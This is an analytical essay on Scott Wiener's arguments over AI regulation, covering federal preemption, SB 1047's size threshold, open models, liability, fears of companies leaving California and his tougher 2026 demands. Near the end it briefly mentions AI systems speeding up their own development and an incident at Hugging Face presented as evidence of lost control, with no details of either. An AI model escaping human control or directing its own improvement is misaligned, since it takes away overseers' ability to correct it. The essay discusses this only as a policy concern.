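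Republicans then tried and failed to put a moratorium into the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. While the order was still a draft, Wiener told The New Republic that a president "can't nullify state law by executive order". He was right, which is why the order relies on lawsuits and funding. In a Washington speech in February 2026, he called the Republicans' broad approach "ham-handed" because it would have swept away laws against deepfake revenge pornography, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption*.

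He also thinks a ban with no federal rules behind it would be open to legal challenge. The Ninth Circuit's 2022 decision upholding his net neutrality law gives him some support. The court reasoned that the Federal Communications Commission had given up its own power to impose such rules and so could not forbid states to impose them. But that ruling limits an agency, and Congress has more freedom. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it gave up federal control of fares and barred the states from regulating them.

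According to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, from the small explainer site Addicting Info, the main court fight by October 2026 was over Colorado's AI law. That law covers AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the case may settle little about laws like SB 53.

A more serious federal offer came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced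 AI. Still, it partly met Wiener's objection to the moratorium, because it offered federal requirements in return for the freeze on state laws.

Since his election, Wiener has asked Congress for a strong federal regulator. He pointed MIT Technology Review, Newsroom America's source, to legislation by Khanna, who had signed the letter against SB 1047. On 3 December he called for "very strong action" within the new Congress's first 100 days, and said there was no time to "take a year or two to figure it out" (Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He describes himself as only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress can do it.

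He also opposes broad preemption, arguing that states serve as laboratories. This is a shift of emphasis. In 2024 he answered critics by saying that Congress could always override California, and in 2025 he complained that it wanted to do so without passing rules of its own. But if states are laboratories, even a good federal law is no reason to stop them from making their own rules. The positions are consistent if federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed. In February he said that SB 53 would make "a good national standard" but should not be the "exclusive approach".

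A federal floor would not give companies the single set of rules they want, and the president may veto it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and he has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI. Any bill he signs would probably override at least some state laws. Wiener may then have to choose between the federal regulator he wants and the state laws he has promised to defend.

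## Light-touch rules and the claim that regulation harms innovation

Wiener's fourth argument is that his rules are too light to harm innovation. He called SB 1047 "light touch" throughout the fight over the bill, and mostly explained the phrase by listing stricter rules he had rejected. In July 2024 he told Kelsey Piper of Vox that he had rejected licences for developers, which some AI chief executives had themselves proposed, and strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Developers also would not need an agency's permission to release a model. In an open letter that month, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he added that the bill did not ban models above a certain size.

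SB 1047 met that definition, though the "light-touch" label suits SB 53 better. The definition mostly concerns whether the state controls developers in advance and barely covers how much they must do. Under SB 1047, a developer would have needed no permission to release a model, but it would have had to pay for an annual audit and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Wiener himself told Piper that SB 1047 was "a serious bill" and "a big bill".

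He also calls his rules "common sense", which differs from "light touch" because it appeals to what most people already agree on. His office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (2024) used the phrase alongside polls showing broad support, and Piper mentioned a poll in which 77 percent of Californians favoured SB 1047. But the public can favour very strict rules, so the phrase doesn't limit what a legislator may ask for. In his 2026 platform, Wiener asks for much more than SB 53 requires, and he promises "common sense guardrails" without mentioning a light touch.

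### Start-ups and the size threshold

Around 140 founders signed a letter by the start-up investor Y Combinator warning that SB 1047 could "gravely harm" California's ability to keep its AI talent, according to Axios' *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead Newsom's working group, argued similarly in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024) that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not predict every use of their models and would become defensive. Li had a stake in the matter because her own start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024).

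Wiener replied that the bill did not cover start-ups. He had added the $100 million cost test to ensure this, and announced the change at a town hall covered in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* (2024).

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, replied to Wiener at length on 2 August. It said that many AI start-ups had raised more than $100 million, and that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. It compared the threshold to the definition of a supercomputer in 1990s export controls, which would now include a smartphone.

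Most of this criticism does not apply to the bill. A company that raises $100 million rarely spends all of it on training one model. The smartphone comparison fails because the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As computing got cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would eventually have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the bill. The firm also counted three existing models above a lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

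The firm did find one real gap in the July text, which had no cost test for fine-tuning. Wiener added the $10 million minimum that month, in the package of changes that Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes.

Wiener was wrong about the timing. In June 2024 he told a San Francisco conference, according to Axios, that the threshold was for models that "frankly don't exist and won't soon". The first model widely estimated to have passed 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it would have covered a model within two months of taking effect. xAI was then a start-up by age, at less than two years old, but it had raised about $12 billion. Wiener was right about the founders who signed the letter, who had not raised such sums.

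The threshold could not protect start-ups from indirect harm, though. Many build their products on a large developer's model, and Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that they could suddenly lose access if a court ordered that model shut down.

Newsom argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill's size threshold could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it somewhere risky. Wiener complained that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. A size threshold can do both, since it misses small dangerous models and burdens harmless uses of large ones. Lowering it would have covered more dangerous models but also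 more start-ups.

Newsom wanted rules to account for how people use a model. The problem with relying on such rules is that the worst uses are already crimes. Ari Kagan, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, told the town hall that a law against terrorism would not stop a terrorist with a powerful model. Newsom accepted part of this argument, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before it acted. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold as SB 1047. His objection to regulating by size therefore probably mattered less to him than what SB 1047 required of companies above that threshold.

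### Open models

Li predicted that a compulsory "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could delete. Wiener had amended the bill before she wrote, and said the shutdown duty now ended once a model left its developer's possession. But Andreessen Horowitz argued that the exemption in the July text covered only modified copies, so a developer would still have needed a way to shut down the original model wherever it was. The final text limited the duty to models "controlled by the developer", a change the Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed among Wiener's concessions to open-source programmers.

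Li also feared for university research. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but worried that they would cross it if public investment grew. She called for more public investment without mentioning CalCompute, the bill's own plan for it.

Piper asked Wiener about start-ups that had benefited from Llama, the family of models that Meta lets anyone download, and worried that fear of liability would deter Meta from releasing the next one. Wiener pointed to the shutdown amendment and another that moved responsibility to anyone who substantially changed a model. Neither amendment removes the worry, because Meta would have remained responsible for most altered copies of a covered model. Anyone who downloads an open model can train away its safeguards for far less than $10 million.

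SB 1047 would therefore have burdened open releases more than closed ones, at least at the frontier. Whether that was a flaw depends on how dangerous the models are, because removable safeguards also make a dangerous open model hard to contain. SB 53 avoids the problem because it does not forbid any release.

### Prison and lawsuits

Early drafts of the bill made developers certify their safety work under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." This was false, because perjury means lying under oath and does not cover honest mistakes. Wiener made this point in his letter of reply, and Brookings later confirmed it in an analysis of false claims about the bill. Wiener still removed the criminal penalty in August.

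Andreessen Horowitz made a better version of the complaint. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but said that executives would have to swear to uncertain predictions. It argued that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements less informative. This could also happen under SB 53, which depends on companies' disclosures and penalises misleading ones.

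Wiener usually argued that people could already sue developers. The firm replied that software contracts often block negligence claims over purely financial losses. That matters little in a catastrophe, since most of the people killed or injured would have no contract with the developer. The firm's stronger argument was that the bill created new duties and penalties, and a power to have a model shut down or deleted.

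Wiener's letter understated the attorney general's powers. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety work "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but the bill's final text also allowed a penalty when a violation posed an imminent threat, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

The firm also called the bill vague, noting that it defined "reasonable assurance" only as something short of certainty. Wiener changed the standard to "reasonable care", which *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on the bill's campaign site, described as the most common standard in existing tort law. The change made the bill less vague, because courts have applied that standard for generations. But they had never applied it to training a frontier model, so companies would have had to wait for the first cases to learn what it required.

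### Whether companies would leave California

OpenAI warned Wiener in August 2024 that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". According to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* (2024), he called the prediction "nonsensical" because the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, even one that moved to Miami. He added that opponents of the state's 2018 privacy law had also predicted an exodus that never came.

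Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill's text never mentioned doing business in California. The firm concluded that courts would not apply the bill to developers elsewhere, so companies could escape it by moving. Courts might well have read the bill as Wiener did, but his argument depended on their doing so. The firm also pointed out that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had both recently lost technology jobs. Those losses came before SB 1047 and during national layoffs, so they are weak evidence about the effects of AI rules.

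AI companies have not left California en masse since SB 53 took effect. Newsom wrote in his SB 1047 veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the best known, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, still have their headquarters in the Bay Area. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. This is good evidence against the strongest predictions of an exodus, at least for a law as mild as SB 53, but it doesn't show what would have happened under SB 1047, the bill that prompted those predictions.

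The fact that companies stayed also does not show that regulation places no burden on them. If Wiener is right that moving would not free a company from the law, companies would have no reason to leave because of it, however heavy it was. Regulation could also delay a product, keep an office smaller or deter someone from founding a start-up. The Digital Insider reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices in 2024 because of uncertainty over regulation. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta had held back AI products from the European Union, citing its rules, without closing their businesses there.

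The privacy law that Wiener cites caused no exodus of companies, but a 2019 assessment for California's attorney general put the initial cost of complying with it at about $55 billion. SB 53 must cost far less because it covers only a few companies. Those companies can easily absorb the cost, and the boom in AI investment would hide any small effect on growth.

Wiener also argued that safety rules help innovation. He told the investors that a disaster could destroy public trust and, with it, the industry's "license to experiment". The argument is plausible, since an accident at one developer could bring harsh rules for all developers. But it justifies a rule only if the rule makes an accident less likely, and California has little evidence yet that SB 53 does.

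### Wiener's demands in 2026

In February 2026 Wiener was still describing SB 53 as a "transparency bill", according to Route Fifty. By May he was telling voters, in his campaign's *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), that transparency was not enough. The platform proposes minimum safety standards, a federal regulator under civilian control, and independent third parties to check that developers meet the standards. Developers that fell short would face "steep fines", and courts could halt development at a company that broke the standards repeatedly and wilfully. Companies would also have to publish their complete "model specs", the documents that set out how they want a model to behave. They could redact trade secrets, but the regulator could read the redacted text.

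The platform goes much further than SB 53. It mostly returns to SB 1047, which also had outside audits, a standard that developers had to meet and a role for the courts. Early drafts of SB 1047 included a regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In August 2024 Wiener told Lawfare that he was "not wedded" to it, and he dropped it at Anthropic's suggestion. The platform still fits his earlier definition of a light touch, since it requires no licence and would let a court stop a company only after it had broken the rules.

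In an interview with MIT Technology Review in November, hours after his victory, Wiener called for testing, audits, whistleblower protections and a kill switch, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Newly Elected California Congressman Scott Wiener Vows Push* (2026). SB 1047 had contained all four, but his stated aim was new. "We need to slow this down," he said, warning that society could "sleepwalk into a disaster", according to Newsroom America's fuller account.

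On 3 December Wiener called for measures that went well beyond SB 1047. He wanted to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Lotz reported that the block would last until strong guardrails were in place, "if ever". Wiener also wanted Congress to cap the computing power used for research, development and training, and to direct computing towards consumer products and safety research. He called for "a real regulator" as well.

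These demands break two of the limits Wiener set in 2024. A block that lasts until the government is satisfied is a form of prior approval, and at the 2024 town hall he had rejected licences, saying "I don't want the government involved in deciding" which models companies could train. A cap on training would probably rule out the largest models, although he had promised that SB 1047 did not ban any model for its size.

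He has not said how large the cap would be, or whether it would apply per model or per company. The block on recursive self-improvement also needs a definition. Newsroom America describes it as AI contributing "meaningfully" to its own advancement, which could include an ordinary coding assistant that an AI researcher uses at work. A narrower rule might cover only systems that design and train their successors with little human direction, but somebody would have to decide what counts as "little".

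The closest thing to a detailed proposal is Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. It would also add criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. If this is the Khanna legislation that Wiener praised in November, he has moved close to supporting prison terms, a prospect he rightly called a scare tactic in 2024.

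Wiener's defence of SB 1047 also no longer fits what he is asking for. He used to say that his rules would not interfere with innovation, but a cap on research computing is meant to slow one kind of innovation, the building of more capable models. He could answer that his plan leaves computing for consumer products, so the public would go on benefiting from AI. That position is coherent, but he would have to argue that the benefits of the delay outweigh its harms, an argument he could avoid when he called his rules "light touch".

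### Why the demands grew

Wiener's explanation is that the danger has grown. In the November interview, he called a report published the day before by the research group METR "very concerning". *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

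The report gives him a serious reason to worry about self-improvement, which he did not try to limit in either of his California bills. It supports a weaker claim than the one he made in December, when he called self-improving AI "the definition of loss of control". Research can speed up while people still direct it, although they then have less time to notice a mistake. The attack on Hugging Face that summer is better evidence of lost control. Both the report and the attack came after the May platform, so neither can explain it.

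Some opponents of SB 53 warned in 2025 that a modest law would lead to heavier ones, and they can cite later events as support. About six weeks after the law took effect, Wiener predicted that audits could return, according to Broadband Breakfast. His platform says that federal disclosure rules "must build on" SB 53.

Wiener proposed the heavier bill first and accepted the modest one, SB 53, after a veto, so SB 53 did not lead him to want audits. This counts against a simple version of the theory that modest rules lead to heavier ones. But a modest law can still make a heavier one easier to pass. Legislators can now amend existing definitions and reporting duties, and when an incident exposes a gap, supporters of heavier rules will argue that closing it is learning from experience.

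The election probably also mattered. Miller reported in *Two progressives, one congressional seat* (2026) that Wiener and Connie Chan clashed in an autumn debate over who would regulate AI more aggressively. That gave Wiener a reason to sound tough during the campaign, but he made his most drastic demands a month after he won.

His evidence best explains the December demands, which address a danger he had hardly mentioned in 2024. The critics' theory better explains the May platform, since he wanted most of those rules before SB 53 existed and returned to them within months of its taking effect. A company that accepted SB 53 because it was light judged the law fairly, but had no assurance about what Wiener would ask for next.
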